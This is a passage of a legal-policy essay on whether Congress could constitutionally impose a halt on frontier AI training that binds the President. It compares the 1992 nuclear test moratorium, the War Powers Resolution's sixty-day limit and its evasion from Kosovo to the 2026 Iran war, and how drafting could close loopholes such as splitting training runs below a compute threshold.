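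Slotkin's bill is clearer about whom it binds, but its constitutional position is weaker. Its limits on nuclear launches and lethal force concern how the armed forces fight, which is close to the command of troops that Jackson thought Congress could not take from the President. Supporters could cite Congress's power to make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces. Congress has strong authority to impose the Sanders and Casar pause on private companies, but it is doubtful that the pause covers the military. A statute that stopped the Defense Department from training its own models would have to specify whom it binds as precisely as Slotkin's bill does, and would still face a harder argument about presidential power than a ban on private training.

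Only the limit on autonomous weapons has a waiver. The Secretary of Defense, acting personally, could waive it for a particular system for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The Secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security required the waiver, and to certify that the system was no more likely than trained human operators doing the same job to produce a result the commander did not intend. Congress would receive notice within five days of certain steps, including fielding the system, with an account of the system's testing and safeguards. Congress would not vote on the waiver and would have to pass a new Act to cancel one.

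A willing Secretary could use this waiver often, which could weaken the statute in practice, but in court it would hurt a President who had ignored it. On Clark's reasoning in the steel case, a President who used an autonomous weapon without the required human judgment, and without asking the Secretary for the certifications, would lose for bypassing the procedure. The President's lawyers could not easily argue that Congress had failed to foresee an emergency when it had written a procedure for one. Because the bill provides a waiver for autonomous weapons but not for nuclear launches or domestic surveillance, a court would assume that Congress meant to allow no exceptions for those two.

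The same reasoning applies to a halt on training. A narrow security waiver, with a time limit and a required finding, would let a President lawfully continue some training during a war, and any training outside its terms would clearly fall in category three. A halt with no waiver is stricter on paper, but it would give the President's lawyers their most sympathetic case, in which Congress had forbidden something the country urgently needed and provided no way to get it.

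Members often put limits like Slotkin's into the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The fiscal 2027 bill is the obvious place for hers. A President who objects to one provision has to weigh it against the military pay, construction and weapons programmes in the same bill.

### The veto and the next Congress

The President can veto any of these bills before it becomes law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member is present.

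President Donald Trump would very likely veto any general halt. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described the technology as a race that the United States was winning against China. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. A later statute would override that order, but the order shows that he opposes the kind of licensing system that Sanders and Casar propose.

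Republicans control both houses of the current Congress, and the Los Angeles Times report describes the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass there. The elections of November 3, 2026, will decide who controls the next Congress. Any bill that has not become law when this one ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Sanders and Casar want theirs to be a top priority if Democrats win both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original supporters, has called for a pause on "day 1". A Democratic majority could pass the bill in the House, but in the Senate it would normally need 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which neither party has held since the 1960s, and would require dozens of Republican votes across the two.

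In December 2020, President Trump vetoed the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, with large majorities in both parties. A limit on AI might therefore survive a veto as part of a defence authorization act even if it would not survive as a separate bill. More often, Presidents sign the whole bill and issue a statement promising to apply certain provisions consistently with their powers as Commander in Chief. Such a statement gives notice of a future dispute but does not change the law.

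A halt could also bind a President who never had the chance to veto it. If one President signs the Act, it remains in force under the next, and repealing it requires a majority in both houses and usually 60 senators. This is probably the most likely way for a President to face a statutory halt that he opposes. An override would give a court stronger evidence of Congress's will, as it did with the Taft-Hartley Act, but Jackson's test does not require one.

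A failed attempt to halt training could leave Congress in a weaker position than no attempt. If Congress voted down a halt, or the part of it that covered the military, a President's lawyers could cite the vote, as Black and Frankfurter cited the rejected seizure amendment, to argue that Congress had considered the restriction and refused it. A bill that dies in committee would be much weaker evidence of refusal, since most bills die there, and a bill that both houses pass and the President vetoes would hardly be evidence that Congress consented, though neither bill would restrict the President.

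The need for votes also affects the choice among the three forms of halt. A bill that can win a reluctant President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses, will probably resemble Obernolte's bill more than Sanders and Casar's. Obernolte's bill leaves the decision to stop training to a member of the President's cabinet.

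## The nuclear test moratorium of 1992

In October 1992 a statute suspended underground nuclear tests. It restricted the government's own work on a strategic weapon and did not bind any private company. The government owned the warheads and the test site and paid the laboratories. A President who defied the statute would have been defending control of the country's own arsenal, a stronger position than Truman had when he seized the steel mills.

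The United States counts 1,054 nuclear test explosions it has set off since 1945, 928 of them in Nevada (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). The House passed several test-ban measures in the 1980s, but none survived the Senate (Los Angeles Times, 1992). By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had stopped testing. The House put a one-year moratorium into the annual bill funding energy and water projects, with an exception if the former Soviet Union tested. The White House "strongly" objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, arguing that underground tests kept the nuclear deterrent credible.

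The Senate Appropriations Committee preferred to let the President conduct nuclear tests for safety reasons once he had certified to Congress that a test was in the national interest. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell replaced that language with a timetable for ending tests altogether. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment became section 507 of the final Act.

### The terms of section 507

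U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) set out three periods:

- From October 1, 1992, to June 30, 1993, the United States could conduct no underground test of a nuclear weapon.
- From July 1, 1993, it could conduct up to five tests in each reporting period, and no more than 15 over four fiscal years.
- After September 30, 1996, it could conduct none, unless a foreign state tested after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

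In the middle period, the President had to send Congress a report listing the planned tests and then wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a joint resolution disapproving the report. The President could veto that resolution, so Congress would have had to override a veto to stop tests the President insisted on. Most of the tests had to be for safety, and these could involve only weapons fitted with modern safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident and plutonium cores that resist fire. One test in each period could check a weapon's reliability instead, if the President certified that this was vital to national security and Congress did not disapprove within 60 days. The President could also let Britain conduct one of the tests.

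Section 507 also barred the use of money from any Act, for any year, to pay for a nuclear test that the section did not permit. A President who ignored the ban would have had to overcome Congress's control of the Treasury as well as its power to regulate the armed forces. Officials who willfully spend money without an appropriation also commit a crime. A statute halting a government AI project could likewise combine a ban with a funding bar.

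### Bush's objections

President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on October 2, 1992. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called section 507 "highly objectionable" because it might prevent tests needed for a safe and reliable deterrent. He thought it unwise to restrict the number and purpose of tests, and he disliked making American testing depend on another country's actions. He promised to work for new legislation that would allow "a modest number" of tests.

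These are all policy objections. Bush did raise constitutional concerns about two other sections of the Act. One set racial, ethnic and gender criteria for businesses seeking federal money, and the other barred studies of how the government priced hydroelectric power. He argued that the ban on studies could interfere with the President's Article II power to recommend laws, and he said he would interpret it accordingly. His lawyers had therefore checked the bill for intrusions on the presidency, yet he claimed no power to override the clause that stopped him from testing nuclear weapons and only asked Congress to change it.

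Bush never explained why he complied, but he had several reasons to accept the bill. It funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in his home state of Texas, and the election was a month away. He greeted the project's staff and those watching from Texas in *Remarks on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992). The bill's testing restriction also limited him little at first. Senator Bennett Johnston had told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record, that the government planned four or perhaps five tests that year, all but one of them for safety. The law would allow about that many again after a nine-month halt. Bush lost the election and left office in January 1993, while that halt was still in force.

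His compliance is therefore modest evidence of what a President would do under pressure. It is better evidence of what government lawyers thought the law was, because he had nothing to lose by adding a sentence that reserved his powers as Commander in Chief.

### The statute after 1993

*The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) recounts that in February 1993 every national security agency in the new administration favoured carrying out the tests that the law still allowed, five a year for three years. In July, President Bill Clinton instead continued the moratorium as a matter of policy, and the United States conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

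The full prohibition took effect on October 1, 1996. India tested in May 1998 and Pakistan followed later that month, which met the condition in the statute and lifted the ban after less than 20 months. North Korea has tested six times since 2006. The moratorium that Congress imposed in 1992 has had no legal force since 1998, although people often speak of it as still in effect. Presidents have chosen not to test since then, a restraint that the Congressional Research Service calls "voluntary".

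The 1996 prohibition and its exception remain in the U.S. Code. Congress moved them to section 2530 of title 50 in 2003 and rewrote the section in 2013, according to the Code's notes. In December 2025 it repealed section 2530 and enacted the same prohibition and exception as section 6121 of title 10, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. The exception still refers to any foreign test after September 30, 1996, so the tests of 1998 trigger it in the new section as they did in the old one, although opponents of testing could argue that Congress would not keep re-enacting a provision that had no effect. Section 6121 also denies funds for maintaining the ability to test in the atmosphere, with no such exception.

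The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposed that Congress amend the law so that a President could resume explosive tests only for technical reasons, but Congress has not done so.

### Trump's order of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*, 2025). Trump did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions. On November 2, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government would conduct only "non-critical explosions". *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a security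 centre at Stanford University, interprets this to mean subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. The moratorium does not cover these experiments, and the government carried out 34 of them between 1992 and May 2024.

According to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme inside the Energy Department, announced a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada that was meant to help detect other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). As of early October 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear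 testing.

No official appears to have claimed that Article II allows the President to test in defiance of a statute, and none needed to, because the foreign tests had already lifted the ban. An underground test today would probably fall in Jackson's category one, since Congress has authorized military experiments with atomic energy in general terms. DiNanno defended the order by repeating American charges that Russia and China have conducted secret explosive tests, which both deny. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that his colleague Christopher Yeaw used suspected Chinese testing to justify preparations.

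The closest thing to a claim of overriding presidential power is in the Energy Department's plan for the nuclear stockpile. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to the plan, the President can declare a national emergency and waive all "applicable statutory and regulatory restrictions". The passage concerns environmental and safety rules that would slow preparations for a test. It would be a weak basis for defying an express ban if, as Jackson thought, emergency powers come from statutes.

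The allegations against China and Russia expose a weakness in the 1992 drafting. Section 507 did not define a nuclear test or name anyone to decide whether a foreign state had conducted one. This made no difference in 1998, when India and Pakistan announced their tests. If they had not tested, a President could have declared the ban lifted based on disputed intelligence about a very small explosion in China. A halt on frontier training that ended when a rival country trained a comparable model would let a President lift it on similarly disputed intelligence, which judges would be reluctant to second-guess. Congress could make that harder by requiring a published finding that the rival's model met a stated threshold, and a vote before the halt ended.

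The Arms Control Association notes that members of Congress introduced bills to block explosive testing days after Trump's post. If one became law without an exception and the President ordered a test anyway, the dispute that never arose in 1992 would arise, and it would fall in category three.

### Whether developing a weapon is part of command

The President would then have to argue that testing a weapon is part of commanding the forces that use it. Supporters of the statute would answer that testing falls under Congress's power to raise, support and regulate those forces.

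Congress's case starts with its power to choose which weapons the armed forces get by deciding what to pay for. When Congress cancels a weapons programme, no one suggests that it has taken over command. If weapons development belonged to the President, Congress's refusal to build a new bomber would be as doubtful as an order telling a general where to attack. Congress also created the nuclear programme by statute. Counsel Stack's *Authority of Commission* reproduces the law that authorized the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, to experiment with atomic energy for military uses and to produce weapons. The NNSA now does that work and, as CISAC points out, would run any test, although Trump addressed his order to the Department of War. A President who orders a test is therefore telling a civilian agency to use powers that Congress gave it, which looks more like executing a statute than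 commanding troops.

The President's best reply is that keeping a weapon ready is different from making one. Congress may decline to supply a warhead, but once the forces have it, the commander needs to know whether it works. Armies test-fire their guns, and navies test-launch missiles from submarines, for the same reason. Nuclear weapons deter an enemy without being fired, so doubt about their reliability limits a President's options before any war begins. Bush objected to section 507 on similar grounds, though he presented this as a policy objection. A ban could also determine how the country fights by leaving a President unwilling to rely on a particular weapon. The "widest latitude" Jackson allowed for force turned against the outside world would help the President more here than it helped Truman.

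Congress has the stronger argument where a weapon is new. The case is closer for a weapon already in service, but Congress may make rules for the forces and withhold money, and Bush's silence suggests that his lawyers thought those powers covered testing. By the same reasoning, training a new frontier model for the military resembles developing a warhead, and Congress could forbid it. A President would have a stronger claim to retrain a model already in use, for example one that guides air defences and has begun to fail because the enemy changed its tactics. A statute could allow for that by letting the military maintain fielded systems using less than a set amount of computing, much as section 507 permitted a few tests of existing warheads. Limits on fighting itself would interfere even more directly with the President's command.

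### Two bans on research

In 1993 Congress also restricted weapons work that comes before testing. The defence authorization act for fiscal 1994 barred the Secretary of Energy from research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Supporters of the ban feared that small warheads would make nuclear war easier to start. The ban had exceptions, including one for work on the safety and reliability of existing weapons.

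The ban on low-yield weapons research lasted ten years. By 2003 the administration of George W. Bush wanted to study small warheads and complained that the law discouraged useful research. It asked Congress to repeal the ban, although it was willing to assert presidential power elsewhere, as in the surveillance programme it was secretly running and the Justice Department later defended. Congress agreed in November 2003 but still required its specific authorization before engineering development of a low-yield weapon could begin. Congress loosened the remaining limits in 2018, and the navy fielded a low-yield version of an existing warhead within two years.

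This is the closest precedent for a halt on training inside the government, because it stopped research before there was a weapon to command. It named the responsible officer and described the forbidden activity by what it might produce. The breadth of "could lead to" was probably useful, because laboratories that cannot tell exactly what is forbidden tend to avoid anything close to it. The administration was complaining about this effect.

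Congress had less success with Total Information Awareness, a programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA wanted software to find signs of terrorist plots in very large collections of records, including those of ordinary people's travel and purchases. After a public outcry, Congress restricted the programme in February 2003, and DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May. In September, Congress barred spending on it from that year's defence appropriations or any other Act, and the programme's office closed.

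But the same provision exempted certain tools for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, which a classified annex described. The journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that major components had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency. The core prototype system had been renamed "Basketball" and another component "Topsail". Congress itself had publicly ended a programme by name while secretly paying for parts of the work to continue elsewhere, so the President had not overridden it. Congress could do the same with a halt that named a particular AI project. A computing threshold would be harder to evade by renaming, if it covered every agency and had no secret exception.

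### How AI training differs

Congress can usually learn that someone has tested a nuclear weapon. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization preparing to enforce the international test-ban treaty, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that its monitoring system will have 337 facilities and is more than 90 percent ready. The facilities detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Very small explosions are harder to detect. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the Nevada experiment of September 2026 imitated one method of hiding them, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. A training run produces no shock wave, and although a data centre's demand for electricity is visible, it is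 hard to tell from outside whether the machines are training a new model or running an old one for customers. An administration could therefore violate a halt by training a model in a classified facility for months before Congress found out.

The government owned the whole nuclear programme, so Congress could stop it by withholding money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI training themselves. A funding bar would stop a military project, but a private laboratory could continue with its investors' money unless Congress prohibited the training directly. Unlike a ban on nuclear tests, which takes no product away from anyone, that prohibition would have to cover companies whose models have large civilian uses.

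Presidents have had little reason to resist the limits on nuclear testing. The United States had already conducted more than a thousand tests, and its laboratories can now check the stockpile with computer simulations and subcritical experiments. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration said in 2024 that there was no technical reason to test. A President who believed that a rival was about to train a model that would give it a decisive advantage would feel much more pressure to defy a halt on AI training than Bush or Clinton felt to defy the testing moratorium.

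According to the Congressional Research Service, the government would need 24 to 36 months to prepare an underground nuclear test. Congress could hold hearings, cut off funds or pass a new law in that time. An AI laboratory with a working data centre needs no such preparation and could finish a training run before Congress voted.

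## The War Powers Resolution and its sixty-day limit

Because a President can act faster than Congress can vote, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a deadline in advance. A President who sends troops into fighting without Congress's approval must stop after 60 days unless Congress votes to let the operation continue. The Resolution is the best-known statute that orders a commander-in-chief to stop, and Presidents have had half a century to look for ways around it.

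### How the limit works

Congress passed the Resolution in the last years of the Vietnam War. President Richard Nixon vetoed it in October 1973, partly because he thought the 60-day limit was unconstitutional. Both chambers overrode the veto on November 7, the House by 284 votes to 135 and the Senate by 75 to 18.

Section 4(a)(1) requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The 60-day limit in section 5(b) runs from the date of that report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier. The President can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The limit does not apply if Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation, extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United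 States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* points out that, under section 8, the Resolution does not give the President authority to fight anyone he chooses for 60 days, though people sometimes read it that way.

Section 5(c) lets Congress end an unauthorized operation sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the President does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device, which left that section with little or no legal force. Congress can still use a joint resolution, but the President can veto it.

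The deadline also depends on a report that the President writes. Most Presidents have reported "consistent with" the Resolution without citing section 4(a)(1), which leaves room to argue that the 60 days never started. Congress foresaw that a President might not report at all, so the 60 days can also run from the date a report was due. But Congress did not name anyone outside the executive branch to decide whether one was due.

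In 1983, after gunmen killed American marines in Lebanon, Congress itself declared by statute that the 60-day clock had started on August 29, and it authorized the marines to stay for 18 months. President Ronald Reagan signed the law but refused to concede that he would have needed its permission to keep them there after the 60 days ended.

### Whether Congress may set a deadline

The executive branch's most important opinion on the limit is *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980). John Harmon wrote it as head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch in practice. At the time, Iran was holding American diplomats hostage and the government was considering a rescue or a reprisal.

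Harmon thought President Carter could order a rescue, retaliate against Iran or repel an attack on vital interests in the Gulf, all without asking Congress. But he accepted that Congress could set the 60-day limit. He reasoned that the limit in practice shifts the burden to the President to convince Congress that the troops are still needed, and that this does not unconstitutionally intrude on executive power. He also concluded, three years before *Chadha*, that Congress could not end hostilities by concurrent resolution.

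This concession helps supporters of a halt on AI training. If Congress may tell a President to stop using troops who are already fighting, a law telling one to stop a training run should be easier to justify. But Harmon relied partly on the 30-day extension, which he thought flexible enough to protect the President's role as commander in any situation he could imagine. That part of his reasoning would not support a halt with no exception for military necessity.

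Later Presidents have been less accommodating. When George H. W. Bush signed the authorization for the Gulf War in 1991, he said he was not changing the executive branch's longstanding position on the Resolution's constitutionality. An OLC opinion written before the 2003 invasion of Iraq implied that Congress could not limit the President's power to respond to a sufficiently serious threat. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, notes that the government never relied on the opinion but has not formally withdrawn it. In 2026 President Trump said that requiring him to seek authorization after 60 days was "totally unconstitutional."

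Some Republicans have claimed that every President since Nixon has considered the limit void. The journalist Charlie Savage disputes this in *Republicans and the myth* (2015). He distinguishes the 60-day limit from the much weaker provision on concurrent resolutions, and cites Harmon's opinion as evidence that the executive branch has accepted the limit. A general reservation about the Resolution, like Bush's, also differs from a decision to defy section 5(b). Presidents have made many such reservations, but they have usually given another reason why the deadline did not apply to them.

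Harmon's opinion relied on a narrower definition of "hostilities" than the one a House committee had given in 1973. The committee had included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired, if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Harmon preferred the reading that the State and Defense Departments had given Congress in 1975, which required American units to be actively exchanging fire with opposing forces and excluded irregular or infrequent violence. He also doubted that the reporting duty covered troops who defended themselves when attacked where they were lawfully stationed, because nobody had "introduced" them into hostilities.

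### Kosovo and Libya

In March 1999 President Bill Clinton joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo. A resolution authorizing the air war failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie, but the House also refused to order a withdrawal. In May Congress passed an emergency spending law that included money for the campaign. The bombing lasted 78 days.

OLC argued in 2000 that Congress had authorized the Kosovo campaign to continue past the sixty-day deadline by funding it. Section 8(a)(1) of the Resolution was meant to rule out that argument, because it forbids inferring authority from an appropriation that does not specifically grant it. OLC replied that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate how a later Congress must express its approval. That reply is reasonable, since any Congress can amend an earlier statute, but it treats a vote to fund troops already in combat as consent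 to the campaign, which many members did not mean to give.

Representative Tom Campbell and other members of Congress sued during the campaign. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case because they lacked standing, which requires plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. The court noted that Congress could have forbidden the use of American forces or cut off their funds, and that the members had lost those votes. It did not decide whether Clinton had broken the law.

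President Barack Obama had no such appropriation when he joined the air campaign in Libya in March 2011. American aircraft and drones were still taking part when the 60 days ended on May 20. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in June that the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. He did not claim that Obama could violate the Resolution.

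Two senior government lawyers, Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, had told the White House that the operation did count as hostilities and that Obama had to end it or scale it back. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, sided with Koh, and Obama adopted their view, although Presidents do not usually overrule OLC. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, but on the same day it rejected a bill to restrict funding for it, and the campaign continued until October.

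### The boat strikes and Venezuela

On September 2, 2025, the Trump administration began killing people on boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and it later extended the attacks to the Pacific. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in early November. By that week, the administration had acknowledged 16 strikes and at least 67 deaths, according to Common Dreams' *Senate GOP Kills Bill That Would Block Trump Boat Bombings* (2025).

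T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities because they put American troops in little danger. Drones carried out most of them, and nobody on the boats could hit the ships that launched the drones. (Fidell and Lepper (2026), in *On the Gaiser Nomination*, call Gaiser the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying both the boat strikes and the later war with Iran.) Danger to American troops had been only one of Koh's four limits. If it alone decides the question, the sixty-day limit does not apply to attacks on people who cannot shoot back, no matter how many are killed or how long the attacks last. On November 6 the Senate voted 51 to 49 against a resolution to stop the strikes and block an attack on Venezuela.

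In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, whom the administration wanted to try in New York. The administration described the raid as military support for law enforcement. *Trump's Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown 'Gloss' Idea* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the law professor Franklin Rosenblatt, says the government reportedly relied on a 1989 OLC opinion that a President can override the United Nations Charter. Rosenblatt puts the raid in Jackson's category three because the Charter, a treaty that the Senate approved, forbids such attacks. A treaty is a weaker basis for category three than a statute, since courts often decline to enforce treaties that Congress has not written into domestic law.

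The raid ended long before the 60-day limit could matter. When senators tried to forbid further action in Venezuela, Republican leaders objected that the resolution could not use the Senate's fast procedure because no hostilities were under way. The same argument about what counts as hostilities had already been used to avoid the deadline. The Senate split 50 to 50 on the objection, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in its favour, which blocked the vote on the resolution.

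### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump reported to Congress on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. Neither Koh's argument nor Gaiser's would easily cover this war, because it was large and involved heavy exchanges of fire.

Trump ordered a ceasefire on April 7 and used it to meet the deadline. On May 1 he wrote to the leaders of both houses that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated", according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that a ceasefire pauses or stops the sixty-day clock. Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* reports that Trump told reporters on May 1 that he did not think Congress could constitutionally demand an authorization debate. In the letter,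 however, he promised to keep Congress informed "consistent with the War Powers Resolution".

Anderson traces this argument to earlier administrations, which treated a series of clashes as separate operations, each with its own 60-day limit. President Joe Biden did this with air strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. Anderson thinks Trump stretched the argument much further, since the navy was still blockading Iranian ports and on April 19 had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. Senate critics made the same objection in the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026), arguing that the blockade and the continued use of lethal force were themselves hostilities. The statute supports their view because it covers imminent as well as actual fighting. On May 7 American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas, and an official told Axios that this did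 not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

One week before Trump's letter, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, signed a memorandum defending the war under international law. He argued that the bombing was part of a conflict under way since at least June 2025, when American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites, because the ceasefire that followed had not formally ended it. Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) quotes his reasoning: "If a conflict has not ended, then it must be ongoing." The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because "armed conflict" in international law and "hostilities" in the Resolution are different terms. Still, after justifying the bombing on the ground that the 2025 ceasefire had left the conflict open, the administration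 treated the next ceasefire as ending hostilities in order to stop the sixty-day clock.

In an unprecedented step, the House then voted 215 to 208 on June 3, and the Senate 50 to 48 on June 23, for a concurrent resolution directing Trump to end the hostilities. NIAC Action's *Congress Must Sue Trump to End Illegal Iran War*, a statement from an Iranian-American campaign group, calls the measure legislation. The administration ignored it as not legally binding, and after *Chadha* that view was probably right. The votes could still matter in court as evidence of Congress's will, but they could not create a legal duty. A halt on AI training passed in the same form would leave laboratories free to continue.

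The truce collapsed in July. Trump notified Congress that military action had resumed on July 7, and his administration regarded the letter as opening a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. By July 22 American forces had bombed Iran for 12 nights in a row. The war continued after early September, when the new period ended even by the administration's count. The Senate rejected further concurrent resolutions by 49 to 50 on September 24 and by 48 to 51 on November 19. The second vote came after elections in which Republicans lost both houses of the next Congress.

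On September 24 NIAC Action sued Trump in federal court in Washington. According to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*, the group based its standing on injuries to its members' relatives in Iran and asked for a declaration that the war violates Article I. No court appears to have ruled on the 60-day limit in any of the 2025 and 2026 operations.

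### Redefining "training"

From Kosovo to Iran, Presidents have mostly argued that the deadline did not apply to their operations. They have had good reason to prefer this to calling the statute void, because a President who admits that the limit applies and then defies it falls into Justice Jackson's third category and has to prove a constitutional power that Congress cannot restrict. If the operation is not "hostilities", there is no conflict with Congress. Unless a court hears the case, the argument only has to satisfy the President's own advisers, and Obama relied on it in Libya although some of his lawyers disagreed.

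A President facing a halt on frontier training could treat its main terms in the same way.

The word "training" is open to interpretation. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt millions of problems and then adjusting them according to the results. Producing the attempts uses a great deal of computing power but does not change the model. A government lawyer could count only the computing power used for the adjustments as training, and a run well over the threshold might then fall below it.

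The argument about separate clashes could also apply to the definition of "frontier model". Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25, saves it, renames it and trains it with another 6 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither run exceeded the threshold. A time limit would be just as easy to evade. If a waiver allowed military training for 60 days, a President could suspend the run on day 59, declare it terminated and start a new one from the saved copy.

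If the statute restricted "development", officials could describe the same work as research, testing or maintenance. If it made an exception for maintaining models already in military use, they could label other projects as exempt maintenance.

Careful drafting can block most of these arguments. Congress could count every operation that contributed to a model, including those used for earlier versions and for producing its training data. It could provide that interruptions do not restart a time limit. It could also assign the measurement to an outside auditor instead of relying on a report from the President.

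Kosovo shows a risk that the statute imposing a halt cannot remove. If Congress passed a halt and later gave the Defense Department money for a large AI project, OLC could treat the money as permission to train. Congress would have to say in each defence spending law that it was not granting an exception to the halt. Anderson gives the same advice about the Iran war and notes that Congress has recently included such language in other defence laws.

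### Whether the limit still matters

Anderson thinks the Resolution still constrains Presidents, though others call it a dead letter. In his view, Presidents keep their operations within limits their lawyers can defend, because a plain violation would make a lawsuit more dangerous and lose them support in Congress. He calls this "conspicuous compliance".

Libya fits his account well. Koh's legal argument for continuing the operation worked only while it stayed small, and would have failed if the administration had sent in ground troops or greatly increased the bombing. When the navy began protecting merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz on May 4, Hegseth presented this as a temporary, defensive mission "separate and distinct" from the bombing campaign in Iran. Each description matched an argument earlier administrations had used to avoid the deadline.

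But Obama also had political reasons to keep ground troops out of Libya, and it is hard to say how much the statute added to them. Trump suspended the shipping mission after two days, reportedly because foreign diplomats asked him to. There is also little evidence that he agreed to the April ceasefire because of a deadline more than three weeks away. When he wanted to resume bombing in July, he sent Congress a letter and went ahead. Anderson himself concedes that nothing would stop a President who decided to restart major combat.

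The limit's effect on Congress is easier to document. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had opposed earlier attempts to end the war but changed her vote on April 30, citing the approaching 60-day deadline. The measure she supported failed 47 to 50, but the Senate passed the June resolution less than two months later. The deadline gave members of the President's party a reason to oppose him that did not require criticizing the war. It may matter more once Congress has to pay for the war, which had cost over 47 billion dollars by late October, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine, who led many of the attempts to stop the war, said in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Democrats were considering using government funding bills to stop it instead.

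A halt on AI training could shape a President's conduct in a similar way. A laboratory that had to keep each run under the threshold, or pass off new training as maintenance, would probably work more slowly than one with no limit. But a secret training run might produce none of the casualties, costs and news reports that give Congress reasons to revisit a war.

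## Surveillance and interrogation after 2001

From October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 statute required. In the following years CIA officers questioned prisoners using methods that a 1994 statute against torture seemed to forbid. The government kept both programmes secret. Its lawyers defended them partly by reading the statutes narrowly, as Koh later did with "hostilities". But they also claimed that the President could disregard the statutes even if they applied, because Congress has no power to regulate how a commander-in-chief fights a war. A President who openly defied a halt on training would need some version of that claim.

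### The 1978 Act and the secret programme

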